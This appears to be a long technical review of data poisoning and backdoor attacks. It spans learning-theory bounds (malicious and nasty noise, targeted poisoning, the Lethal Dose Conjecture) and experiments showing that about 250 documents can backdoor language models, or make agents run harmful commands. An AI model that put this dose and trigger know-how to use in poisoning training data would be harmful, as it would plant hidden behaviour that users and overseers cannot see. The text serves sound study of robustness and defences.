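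According to the information-bottleneck theory of learning, a network should keep the information it needs to predict the label and discard the rest. The mutual information I(X; Z) between the input X and the last hidden layer's activation Z should therefore rise as the network takes in features and fall as it compresses them.

An ordinary network computes Z from X without randomness, so the true mutual information between them is a constant that depends only on the number of inputs. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the activations throughout training. They checked their estimator on a quantity with a known value, 0.1936, and obtained 0.1929.

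On CIFAR-10 at ε = 10%, the effect depended heavily on the trigger. When the trigger was a small patch, the poisoned images quickly formed their own cluster, which later split into smaller clusters by what the images originally showed. The network had learned the patch early and kept information about the rest of the picture. When the trigger was a faint second image blended over the whole picture, the poisoned images also formed a separate cluster early, but the network discarded nearly everything else about them.

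Triggers that slightly warp the image were an exception to the rule that networks learn triggers first. The warped images stayed mixed with clean ones early in training and separated only later, as the network compressed its representation. In a clean-label attack that combined a patch with adversarial perturbations, the poisoned images were at first scattered among several classes and gradually merged with the target class. A defence that looks for samples the network learns unusually early might therefore catch patches and blended images but miss warped ones.

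Liu and colleagues also scored how closely the target class's mutual information tracked that of the other classes during training. The visible patch often blended in better by this measure than triggers that are much harder for people to see. A trigger's visibility to people is therefore a poor guide to how much it disturbs the representation.

The poison fraction also affects these patterns. At ε = 10%, about half the images labelled as the target class carried the trigger, so the network had thousands of examples from which to learn both the trigger and the varied pictures behind it. At 1%, the target class as a whole looked almost like the others. For blended and warped triggers, the information retained about poisoned images quickly fell to nearly zero. For the patch, the representation of poisoned images carried less information about the network's predictions than at 10%. Liu and colleagues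 attribute this drop to the network having too few examples to connect such varied pictures with the target class.

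## What learning theory proves about any learner

Each result so far applies to one way of learning, such as a linear classifier with squared loss or a network with a quadratic neuron. Learning theorists look for limits that apply to every learner, however much data and computing power it has, and for guarantees that at least one learner can meet.

Most of these results use probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. An unknown rule from a known class of hypotheses, such as all linear classifiers, labels inputs from an unknown distribution. The learner receives N labelled samples and must, with high probability, produce a classifier whose error on new inputs is below a target e. Without poison, this is possible for every distribution exactly when the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that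 the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane can split three points in all eight ways but never four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3.

### Two rules that no learner can tell apart

In 1985 Valiant introduced malicious noise, in which an adversary controls each sample with independent probability ε and can replace it with any input and any label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that no learner can guarantee an error below e once ε reaches e/(1 + e).

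Their proof needs only two hypotheses. Suppose they agree on a common input but disagree on a rare one, which has probability e. The first labels it +1 and the second −1. Whenever the adversary controls a sample, it inserts the rare input with the wrong label. If the first hypothesis is true, the learner receives

- the rare input labelled +1 with probability (1 − ε)e
- the rare input labelled −1 with probability ε
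- the common input with probability (1 − ε)(1 − e).

If the second hypothesis is true, the first two probabilities change places. They are equal when ε = (1 − ε)e, which means ε = e/(1 + e). The training data then look exactly the same under both hypotheses, so more data cannot help. Whichever label the learner gives the rare input, it has error e under one of the two. For e = 0.1, the adversary needs 1/11 of the samples, or about 9.1%. An adversary that controls more can simply leave some of its samples honest. (Kearns and Li use four inputs instead of two, because their learner requests positive and negative examples separately.)

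Random errors do much less harm. If every label flips independently with the same probability, many learners can reach any desired accuracy with enough data, even when that probability is close to one half. The adversary succeeds with 9.1% because it puts all its errors in one place.

A learner that sees only positive examples tolerates even less poisoned data. If exactly one of t rare inputs is negative, the adversary can insert it among the positive examples as often as each of the others appears, and the learner cannot tell which one is negative. Each of the others has probability e/(t − 1), so the adversary needs less than that share of the data. For rules of the form "these features are all present", with 100 possible features and e = 0.1, Kearns and Li's limit on the poisoned share is about 0.1%.

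A learner given both kinds of example can come close to the 9.1% limit. Kearns and Li show that for a finite class, choosing the hypothesis that disagrees with the fewest training samples works whenever ε is below e/4. This method, empirical risk minimisation, may take far too long to compute.

### When the adversary picks its samples

Under malicious noise, the adversary controls a random subset of the data. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, let the adversary read the whole training set before choosing which samples to replace. The number it may replace is still random, averaging εN for a noise rate ε and N samples. An earlier version, *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (1999), proves that no algorithm can then guarantee an error below 2ε, and that any class with a finite VC dimension can be learned with an error as close to 2ε as desired.

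The proof again uses a rare input, now with probability 2ε, on which two hypotheses disagree. The adversary flips the label on half of this input's occurrences, changing a fraction ε of the training set. The input's label then looks like a fair coin toss whichever hypothesis is true. For e = 0.1, the adversary needs only 5% of the samples instead of the 9.1% needed under malicious noise, where it has to outnumber the correct samples. It needs fewer here because each replacement removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one.

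*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a version for empirical risk minimisation in which the adversary can only flip labels. With a budget slightly above e/2, the adversary can make wrong labels a strict majority throughout a region of probability e. Every hypothesis that minimises training mistakes then has an error of at least e.

These limits assume that the learner must commit to one label for each input. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, calculated what changes if it may answer at random, or equivalently report a probability. On the rare input it can answer +1 half the time, which halves its error in the worse of the two cases. The smallest errors that learners can guarantee are as follows, apart from a term that vanishes with more data:

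| Adversary | One label per input | Random answers allowed | Values at ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | ε/(1 − ε) | ½ε/(1 − ε) | 5.3% and 2.6% |
| Nasty, input distribution unknown | 2ε | 1.5ε | 10% and 7.5% |
| Nasty, input distribution known | 2ε | ε | 10% and 5% |
| Nasty, but changes only labels | 2ε | ε | 10% and 5% |

For the third row, the learner can use clean unlabelled inputs instead of knowing the full distribution, though it needs slightly more unlabelled inputs than labelled samples. Trustworthy unlabelled data can therefore reduce the harm from poisoned labelled data.

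Blanc also points out that the older lower bounds depend on a single input that recurs many times in the training set. If no input is that common, a learner that gives one label per input can match the errors in the third column. Photographs and documents rarely repeat exactly, so the factor of two may matter less in practice than those bounds suggest.

Letting the adversary choose which samples to corrupt adds little to the learner's error if the learner must work for every distribution. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, proved that any efficient learner with error e under malicious noise can be turned into one with error of about e(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise. Applying this formula to the malicious errors in the table gives 2ε and 1.5ε, exactly the values in the second row.

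The equivalence fails for learners designed for one known distribution. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient algorithm can learn some classes with malicious noise at rate ε, but no efficient algorithm can learn them to even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate, or any smaller fixed fraction. Blanc and colleagues built these classes specially for the proof. For algorithms whose output does not change when an input is added to the training data twice, once with each label, the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most a factor of two.

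### Targeted poisoning and the VC dimension

None of the limits so far depends on the VC dimension, but the limit does depend on it when the adversary knows which input the model will be tested on. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary that sees both the training set and the test input before replacing up to εN training samples. In the paper's realizable case, some hypothesis in the class labels every input correctly. In its agnostic case, there may be no such hypothesis, so the learner is compared with OPT, the error of the best hypothesis in the class.

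In the realizable case, the smallest error that a learner can guarantee is of order dε, where d is the VC dimension. To see where d comes from, suppose a class can label 21 inputs in every possible way, and one input makes up 96% of the data while the other 20 make up 0.2% each. An adversary that can corrupt ε = 0.1% of the training data can flip half the labels on any one rare input, so the learner has to guess that input's label. If the adversary doesn't know which input the learner will be tested on, it can corrupt only one rare input for all tests, which adds about 0.1% to the error. If it does know, it can corrupt whichever rare input is being tested, so the learner guesses on 4% of test inputs and gets 2% wrong.

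Hanneke and colleagues show that a learner can achieve this order by splitting the training set into about 7εN parts, training a separate model on each and taking a majority vote. With N = 50,000 and ε = 0.1%, there are 350 parts of about 143 samples. The adversary's 50 replacements can affect at most 50 parts, one seventh of the total, so the vote can be wrong only if at least another 36% of the models are already wrong. The probability of this is at most 2.8 times the average error of one model. A good learner with n clean samples has an error of order d/n, and here n is 1/(7ε), so the vote's error is of order dε.

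Training each model on a larger part of the data would make it more accurate, but there would be fewer models, so the adversary could corrupt a larger share of them. The method also gives a certificate for each prediction, because the margin of the vote sets a minimum number of training samples that the adversary must replace to change the answer.

The agnostic case is harder for the learner. Suppose there is one input, its label is a toss of a biased coin, and the two hypotheses are "always heads" and "always tails". A deterministic learner picks one of them based on N tosses. If the coin is heavily biased either way, the learner almost always picks the right hypothesis, so at some bias in between it picks "always heads" half the time. At that bias, changing at most roughly √N tosses is enough to reverse the learner's choice for most sets of tosses. An adversary who knows how the target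 toss landed can therefore make the learner wrong nearly every time, even though the better hypothesis is wrong at most half the time.

Hanneke and colleagues conclude that an attacker can force the error of any deterministic learner up to at least 2·OPT, even when ε is of order 1/√N. They also give a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times OPT plus a term of order dε.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that randomness helps, which earlier work had left open. A learner that makes random choices can keep its error within about √(dε) of OPT, up to logarithmic factors, and no learner can do better. This holds even if the adversary sees the random choices before poisoning the data.

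For the coin, the learner can take a random subset of about 1/ε tosses and go with the majority. At ε = 1%, a subset of 101 tosses contains about one poisoned toss. Changing one toss reverses a majority for heads only if the count is 51 to 50, which happens about 8% of the time with a fair coin. The general method chooses a hypothesis at random, with a preference for fewer training mistakes that is weak enough that replacing a few samples barely changes the odds.

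The expressions dε and √(dε) show only how the error scales, so comparing their values doesn't establish how much more damaging targeted poisoning is when labels are noisy. With d = 20 and ε = 0.1%, they equal 2% and 14%. With the constants in the theorem of Chornomaz and colleagues, the adversary can force at least 0.4 percentage points of extra error at this dose, but the upper bound for the learner exceeds 100% and therefore guarantees nothing.

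### Why most training sets are close to a bad one

The √N in the coin example comes from concentration of measure, a general fact about independent samples. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) uses it to show that if a learner has a small chance of failing by accident, an adversary can deliberately make it fail.

Fix a learner and a test input. Call a training set bad if training on it leads to the wrong answer, and let δ be the probability that N clean samples form a bad set. For any training set S, let f(S) be the number of samples that an adversary must replace to make it bad. Replacing one sample changes f by at most 1. A standard inequality for such functions, due to Colin McDiarmid, bounds the probability that f falls below its average A by at least A:

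P(f(S) = 0) ≤ exp(−2A²/N).

The left side is δ, since f is zero exactly on the bad sets. Rearranging gives

A ≤ √(N ln(1/δ)/2).

With N = 50,000 and δ = 1%, the average of f, the distance to a bad training set, is at most 339 replacements. The same inequality limits how far f can rise above its average, so 679 replacements, or 1.4% of the data, are enough to reach a bad set from 99% of training sets. With five million samples, the same guarantee takes 6,786 replacements, which is only 0.14% of the data.

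The replacement samples can all have correct labels and ordinary inputs, because every bad set in the argument could have been drawn from the clean distribution. This is one explanation of how clean-label poisoning can work. An adversary can do harm just by selecting ordinary data that would have been an unlucky sample if drawn by chance.

The argument makes four assumptions:

- The clean samples are independent.
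- The learner is deterministic, or the bad event depends only on the training set.
- The adversary sees the entire training set before it replaces anything.
- The learner already has some chance of failing on the target.

The adversary also has unlimited time to search for a bad training set. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) removes this advantage by constructing attacks that run in polynomial time, provided the initial chance of failure is not negligible.

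Reducing δ from 10% to 0.01% only doubles the bound on the average distance, from 240 to 480 replacements. The larger bound for smaller δ agrees with the finding by Xu and colleagues that often-misclassified targets are easier to attack, though they did not measure errors across fresh training sets.

Making accidental failure extremely rare can protect a learner. If t models vote and each is usually right on the target, the chance that a majority fail falls exponentially with t. The bound on A then grows as √(Nt), which is larger than t, so it no longer guarantees that a small attack exists. The voting learner of Hanneke and colleagues can therefore be robust on most inputs without contradicting the concentration argument.

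### Room for a backdoor

A backdoor leaves predictions on ordinary inputs unchanged, so the adversary needs a hypothesis class that can fit additional behaviour on other inputs. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, measure this ability by a problem's memorization capacity. The memorization capacity is the largest number k of separate groups of inputs such that, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label the groups, some hypothesis in the class gives those labels and still agrees with the true rule on clean data with probability 1.

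Threshold rules on a line have no capacity to fit wrong labels while classifying all clean data correctly, if the clean data cover the whole line. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true label is +1 from 0.5 upwards. Moving the threshold even slightly misclassifies some clean inputs. Any other class also lacks this capacity when every possible input has positive probability, because a hypothesis that is correct on all clean data is then correct everywhere.

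Linear classifiers have a large memorization capacity when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. If clean images have 3,072 pixel values but vary along only 100 directions, the classifier's weights in the other 2,972 directions have no effect on clean images. Those weights can be set to produce either label along each direction, so the memorization capacity is at least 2,972.

Manoj and Blum prove that an adversary can plant a backdoor if and only if the capacity is above zero. The trigger must leave the true label unchanged, and the learner chooses any hypothesis that fits the whole poisoned training set. In the linear example, a trigger at right angles to the clean data works at any strength. If there are enough unused directions, a random trigger also works, so the adversary does not need to know where the clean data lie.

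A learner that assumes a wide gap between the classes can sometimes detect the attack. If there is enough poison and the trigger moves inputs by no more than the margin between clean samples and the boundary, no classifier with the assumed margin can fit the training set, and this failure shows that something is wrong. Similarly, in experiments by Cinà and colleagues, strong regularisation kept a model from learning the backdoor.

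The capacity is a sharp criterion that real data seldom meet exactly. If clean images vary even slightly along every direction, the 2,972 directions no longer count as unused, but a few poisoned samples could still control the weights along them. The Gaussian theory of Flynn and colleagues handles this case better, because in it vulnerability increases gradually as the variance falls.

The theorem also requires far more poison than real attacks use. It guarantees a backdoor that fails on at most a share e of triggered inputs if the number of poisoned samples is of order d/e, however large the clean training set is. For a linear classifier on 3,072 pixels and a failure rate of 10%, that is about 30,000 samples before constants. Hayase and Oh's attack on a neural network usually succeeded with ten. The theorem must cover every hypothesis that fits the data, including those that treat each poisoned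 sample as an isolated exception, whereas networks trained by gradient descent evidently tend to learn a more general rule.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that the more clean samples a prediction takes to learn, the fewer poisoned samples a learner can tolerate. Let N be the size of the training set, and let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner predicts a given input correctly with a fixed probability. They conjecture that an adversary can reduce any learner to guessing on that input by adding or removing about N/n samples. If N = 50,000 and n = 500, that is about 100 samples.

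Under the conjecture, a learner can tolerate about N/n poisoned samples, and no learner can tolerate many more. The first claim follows from partitioning the data and taking a vote. If 50,000 samples are split into 100 parts of 500 and a model is trained on each part, adding or removing one sample affects one part and changes at most one vote. If 80 models vote for the correct label and 20 for another, the adversary has to change at least 30 votes to produce a tie. Even a unanimous vote can be tied by changing 50, so N/n, which is 100 here, gives only the order of magnitude.

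In this method, a learner that needs half as much data makes it possible to split the training data into twice as many parts. Wang, Levine and Feizi tested this by adding stronger data augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the individual models reached the same accuracy with about half the data, and the number of poisoned samples that the vote could withstand roughly doubled. On a collection of German traffic signs, the models needed between a quarter and a third as much data, and the number of poisoned samples withstood more than tripled. These experiments confirm that efficient learning strengthens the defence, but they do not test whether a different defence could do much better.

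Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of similar training samples, seemed to be a counterexample because they withstood much more poison than partition and vote when the required accuracy was low. The difference largely disappeared when Wang, Levine and Feizi used a nearest-neighbour method for the individual models in the vote, because the advantage had come from a more data-efficient learner.

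The argument for the other side of the conjecture uses two distributions of labelled samples that require different answers on the target. Their total variation distance, Δ, is the largest difference in the probabilities they assign to any event. A learner needs at least about 1/Δ samples to tell them apart. An adversary can make N samples from one look exactly like N samples from the other by changing about ΔN of them. If n is close to 1/Δ, the lethal dose is therefore about N/n.

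In two examples without label noise, the more samples a learner needs, the smaller the share of the data an adversary has to change. In the first, each of M inputs has its own unrelated label, which the learner can only memorise. The learner needs about M samples before it is likely to have seen the target input, and the adversary has to change only the target's share of the data, 1/M. In the second, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into K groups but has to find out which label belongs to which group. It needs about K samples, and the adversary has to change about N/K of the N training samples.

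Wang, Levine and Feizi also present Gaussian classes as a proof of the conjecture, but that argument is incomplete. For K classes, they show that the learner needs at least about K/Δ samples and that ΔN/K poisoned samples are enough, where Δ here measures how much closer the target is to its own class centre than to the next. They do not show that K/Δ clean samples are enough for the learner. When the two centres are almost equally close, finding out which is closer takes about K/Δ² samples, so the dose they derive is larger than N/n.

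The upper limit in the conjecture cannot hold for every task with noisy labels, as a biased coin shows. If the coin lands heads 55% of the time, a learner needs about 160 tosses (n) to identify heads as the likelier side with 90% confidence. With 50,000 tosses (N), N/n is about 300. But heads will lead by about 5,000, so an adversary has to relabel some 2,500 tosses to overturn the majority. As the coin's bias Δ shrinks, n grows as 1/Δ² while the number of relabelled tosses needed falls only in proportion to Δ, so the majority vote withstands about N/√n changes.

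A weaker version holds if the learner has to handle every distribution, including coins that are almost fair. In that setting, the results on targeted poisoning match the proposed scaling. The best error under poisoning is of order dε in the realizable case and √(dε) above OPT in the agnostic case. Replacing ε with 1/n gives d/n and √(d/n), the usual errors for learning from n clean samples. The worst-case error guarantee for 50,000 samples, 100 of them poisoned, is therefore about the same as for 500 clean samples.

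The lethal dose concerns one target at a time, and a learner that only needs a low average error can tolerate more poison. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a method by Kearns and Li that turns an efficient learner needing s clean samples into one that tolerates malicious noise at a rate of about ln(s)/s. For s = 500 this is 1.2%, or about 620 samples in 50,000. At that rate, a random set of 500 samples has about one chance in 500 of containing no poison. If the learner trains on several thousand such sets, at least one is almost certainly clean. The learner can then find a good hypothesis by testing the hypothesis from each set on further data. This test reveals a high average error but can easily miss a mistake on a single input.

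Suya and colleagues make a related objection to using the conjecture for indiscriminate poisoning. An adversary might be able to flip the prediction on each of a thousand test inputs with a different set of 100 poisoned samples, but there may be no single set of 100 that flips them all. Adding up the lethal doses of individual inputs would therefore overestimate the damage that one poisoned training set can do.

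### The best learner and the trained model

Lower bounds of this kind describe the error that even the best learner cannot avoid, and ordinary training can do much worse. Suya and colleagues raised a support vector machine's error on the filtered Enron emails by 33 percentage points with 3% poison. Empirical risk minimisation, which picks the hypothesis with the fewest training mistakes, would have avoided most of that rise. At worst, the clean classifier misclassifies every poisoned sample and a few clean ones. The chosen hypothesis makes no more mistakes than that in total, so it misclassifies at most 3 percentage points more of the clean training samples than the clean classifier does.

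Finding that hypothesis is computationally intractable in general, even for linear classifiers, so support vector machines minimise the hinge loss instead. Under this loss, a distant sample can count for far more than one mistake. Most of the damage on Enron therefore came from the choice of loss, which the limits for an ideal learner do not take into account.

The bounds on targeted poisoning are too loose to be useful for large models. A linear classifier on 3,072 pixels has a VC dimension of 3,073, so dε is about 3 when ε is 0.1%. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Deep networks have far larger VC dimensions, yet many targeted attacks on them fail. The VC dimension depends on which labellings a class could fit, regardless of which ones gradient descent is likely to find.

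The proofs also establish that harmful samples exist without identifying them in a given dataset. Kearns and Li choose the clean distribution to suit the adversary, and the concentration argument guarantees a bad training set nearby without showing what makes it bad. Bounds that depend only on d and ε cannot rank datasets by vulnerability. Separating handwritten 1s from 7s and separating 4s from 9s use the same number of pixels and the same class of linear classifiers, but Suya and colleagues did nearly three times as much damage on 4s and 9s with the same share of poison.

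## Whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters

Most of the formulas so far measure poisoning as a share of the training set, ε = m/N. If an attack's success depends on this share, an adversary facing ten times as much clean data needs ten times as many poisoned samples, and very large training sets are fairly safe. If it depends on the number m, extra clean data gives no protection, and a larger training set may be easier to poison because it draws on more sources that an outsider can reach. Experiments with a training set of fixed size can't show which one matters, because m and ε rise together.

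### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They pre-trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens and contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

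The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens in the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the share fell 22-fold without weakening the attack. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, when they had trained on about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

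The doses were too far apart to establish that the number needed is exactly constant. It lay somewhere between 100 and 250, so it could have more than doubled while the training set grew 43-fold, although the similar learning curves suggest that it grew more slowly than that. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset any diluting effect of the extra clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual text avoid this problem, but they cover only a fourfold range.

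Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments, which kept the model fixed and varied the amount of training data over a wider range. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German. Its success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

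Souly and colleagues fitted equations to these results in which the number of poisoned samples needed grows roughly as log log N, where N is the size of the training set. According to the equation for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hundredfold larger training set raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. They caution that many other equations would fit, and that small changes to the data could lead to a different one.

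*TARE* (2026), a study of backdoor defences, also found that attack success levelled off at 250 poisoned documents in a language model with 410 million parameters. This result matches the earlier threshold, but *TARE* varied the number of poisoned documents in only one model, so it does not test whether the threshold depends on the amount of clean data.

### What else changes the number

Souly and colleagues tested other factors using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success at making the model switch to German depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. At the same learning rate, checkpoints from about a quarter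 of the way through training, halfway and near the end all learned the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches.

Packing more poisoned samples into each batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and concentrating the same number of samples in fewer batches gives it fewer such steps. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate sixteenfold also raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

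Clean data sometimes mattered. In the Llama experiments, 20 poisoned samples were enough at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end, and attacks at the end needed fewer samples if less clean fine-tuning had come before them. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Clean training after the poison also weakened the backdoor, and 100,000 clean examples reduced its success rate to almost zero. The finding that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned samples therefore applies best when those samples are spread throughout training.

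It also applies to backdoors, a different kind of harm from a general loss of quality. Halder and colleagues fitted a power law in the poison fraction to clean perplexity, but they compared models trained on about the same number of tokens, so a power of m would fit equally well. They also used larger poison fractions than most work on backdoors does.

### More demanding behaviours

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex ones need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a software agent run a harmful command. They poisoned only the pre-training data, so the behaviour also had to survive the clean training that turned the model into an agent. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command.

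With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor's success rate was 0% in models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 2,500, it was at most 1.4% at the end of training. With far more poison, 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, the more effective of two triggers succeeded on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. All three models were trained on the same number and share of poisoned documents, so the difference came from model size.

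These results show that 250 documents are not always enough, but not whether the larger amount needed is a fixed number or a fixed share of the training data. With 50,000 documents and the less effective trigger, success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, and random variation was large. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three runs of the largest model with this trigger gave success rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. It is also unclear whether the models given 250 documents never learned the backdoor or lost it in later training. Souly and colleagues found that 100 clean examples chosen to contradict the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo cut its success rate to below 30%.

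Fine-tuning results for a complex behaviour are clearer. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 runs, again with a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action. Whether the model learned the behaviour depended on the number of poisoned examples. It never did with fewer than 750, even when they made up nearly half the training set. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, models often took the harmful action without the trigger.

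### One poisoned sample in a linear model

In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that even one poisoned sample (m = 1) can plant a backdoor in a linear regression or linear classifier if it is strong enough. The model minimises the sum of the losses on all training samples plus a fixed penalty on the squared weights. The adversary doesn't need to see the training set, but must know its size and roughly how large the clean samples' components are along the trigger direction v.

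Suppose first that every clean input has a component of exactly zero along v. The weight vector has two parts, one along v and a remainder at right angles to it. The clean samples' losses depend only on the remainder, and the poisoned sample's loss depends only on the part along v, because that sample lies along v. By Pythagoras' theorem, the penalty is also the sum of a separate penalty on each part. Training therefore solves two separate problems, and the remainder comes out exactly as it would without the poison, so the poisoned model gives the same answer as a clean one on every clean input.

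Only the penalty limits the poisoned sample's effect. With squared loss and penalty λ, the model's response to a trigger of strength α is a fraction α²/(α² + λ) of the output specified by the poisoned label. This fraction does not depend on N, and it reaches 90% when α = 3√λ.

If the clean data have nonzero components along v, Peinemann and colleagues still guarantee a backdoor, but the strength they require grows with the sum of the sizes of those components, and so in proportion to N. This is a worst case, because the proof allows the errors on all clean samples to counteract the poison at once. The guarantee for clean inputs is also weaker, since the error on them is bounded only by N/(N − 1) times the error on the poisoned mixture, plus a term that shrinks as N grows. This bound is useful only if the model fits the mixture well.

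In experiments on four small datasets, one poisoned sample placed along the direction of least variance was enough to make the model give the adversary's answer on every test input with the trigger. Accuracy on clean inputs fell from 82.9% to 81.8% on a spam dataset and from 92.5% to 92.4% on a phishing dataset. However, a simple search for outliers would find the poison in the spam data, because its strength was 10 in a direction where the clean data had a standard deviation of 0.02. The theorem also allows the adversary to adjust the trigger to each test input and make it stronger than it was in training, which may not be possible with a physical trigger.

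### A ridge regression that gives both answers

A small example can reconcile these results. It is only an illustration, and no one has shown that language models behave this way. In ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights, let w be the weight along the trigger direction. Each of m poisoned samples has a trigger of strength α and demands a change r in the output. The N clean samples demand no change, and along v they have mean zero and variance s². If v is unrelated to the other features, training chooses w to minimise

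m(r − αw)² + Ns²w² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives the response to the trigger:

αw = r · mα² / (mα² + Ns² + λ).

The clean data appear only in the term Ns². Take r = 2, which would move a score from −1 to 1, with α = 1, λ = 10 and m = 250:

| Variance of clean data along the trigger | Response at N = 1 million | Response at N = 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

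The score changes sign only if the response exceeds 1, which requires m > (Ns² + λ)/α². When s² is zero, 11 poisoned samples are enough for a training set of any size. When s² is 0.001, the adversary needs 1,011 samples at N = 1 million and 20,011 at N = 20 million, or about 0.1% of the data in both cases. The number of poisoned samples matters while Ns² is much smaller than λ, and their share of the data matters once Ns² is much larger. For s² = 0.001, the change happens around N = 10,000.

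The result also depends on how the penalty scales. Minimising the average loss plus a fixed penalty λ₀ is equivalent to setting λ = Nλ₀ in the summed version. The response then becomes r · εα²/(εα² + s² + λ₀), which depends on the share even if the clean data never vary along the trigger. Flynn and colleagues defined their linear classifiers this way, which is one reason their formulas contain ε but not m.

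Language models are trained by gradient descent, often in a single pass, rather than by minimising a summed loss with a fixed penalty, but the effect can be similar. Suppose each poisoned sample closes 1% of the remaining gap between the response and r, and clean samples leave the response unchanged. After m poisoned samples, the response is r(1 − 0.99ᵐ), so 69 poisoned samples move it halfway to r, however many clean ones come in between. Souly and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate raised the number of poisoned samples needed from 20 to 90. In this example, the same change would raise the number sixteenfold.

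The explanation holds only if clean text has almost no effect on the response to the trigger. The largest model's 260 billion training tokens equal about 155 million documents of the same length as the poisoned ones. For 250 poisoned documents to outweigh them in the ridge formula, s must be less than about 0.13% of α. This is plausible for a phrase that almost never occurs in ordinary text, but a network processes the phrase with parameters that it also uses for other text. Clean training can therefore change the response, which would explain why backdoors fade after the poison stops. A direct test would vary how often the trigger phrase appears in clean documents while keeping the number of clean documents fixed.

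Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the number of poisoned samples that the best learner can withstand grows in proportion to the training set size, N. If the conjecture is correct, learning itself does not limit that number to a near-constant.

### Why feature learning does not give a constant number

Seddik and Seddik present their quadratic neuron as a possible mechanism for Souly and colleagues' finding. But with a fixed number of poisoned samples, the poisoned share ε falls as 1/N, so under their ε^(−1/4) law the trigger's strength must still grow as N^(1/4). The share dropped 22-fold from the smallest to the largest model, so the trigger would have to become about 2.2 times stronger, compared with 4.7 times in the linear model. Souly and colleagues used the same kind of poisoned document throughout and did not strengthen it for larger models.

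According to the theory, an attack with a fixed trigger strength needs a fixed share of poisoned samples to keep its success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of triggered inputs, with the class separation S = 1.5 used earlier. In the limiting formulas for small ε, reducing the share 22-fold lowers the success rate to 15%. The drop is the same with and without feature learning, because for a fixed trigger both success rates depend on ε in the same way.

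The theory assumes unlimited data, no penalty, and clean data that always vary at least a little along the trigger, so it excludes the conditions that gave a constant number of poisoned samples in the ridge example. If λ is negligible, the ridge response becomes r · εα²/(εα² + s²), which is the same function of the share as in Seddik and Seddik's linear model. A feature-learning model with finitely many samples and almost no clean variation along the trigger might also give a constant number, but their paper does not derive this result.

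### When clean data strengthen a backdoor

In the ridge example, adding clean data can only weaken the trigger or leave it unchanged. Some experiments fit this. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing in enough clean data can weaken its attack, and earlier work on training with human preferences found that one kind of backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned. But *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases where poisoned examples had little effect until the researchers added clean ones.

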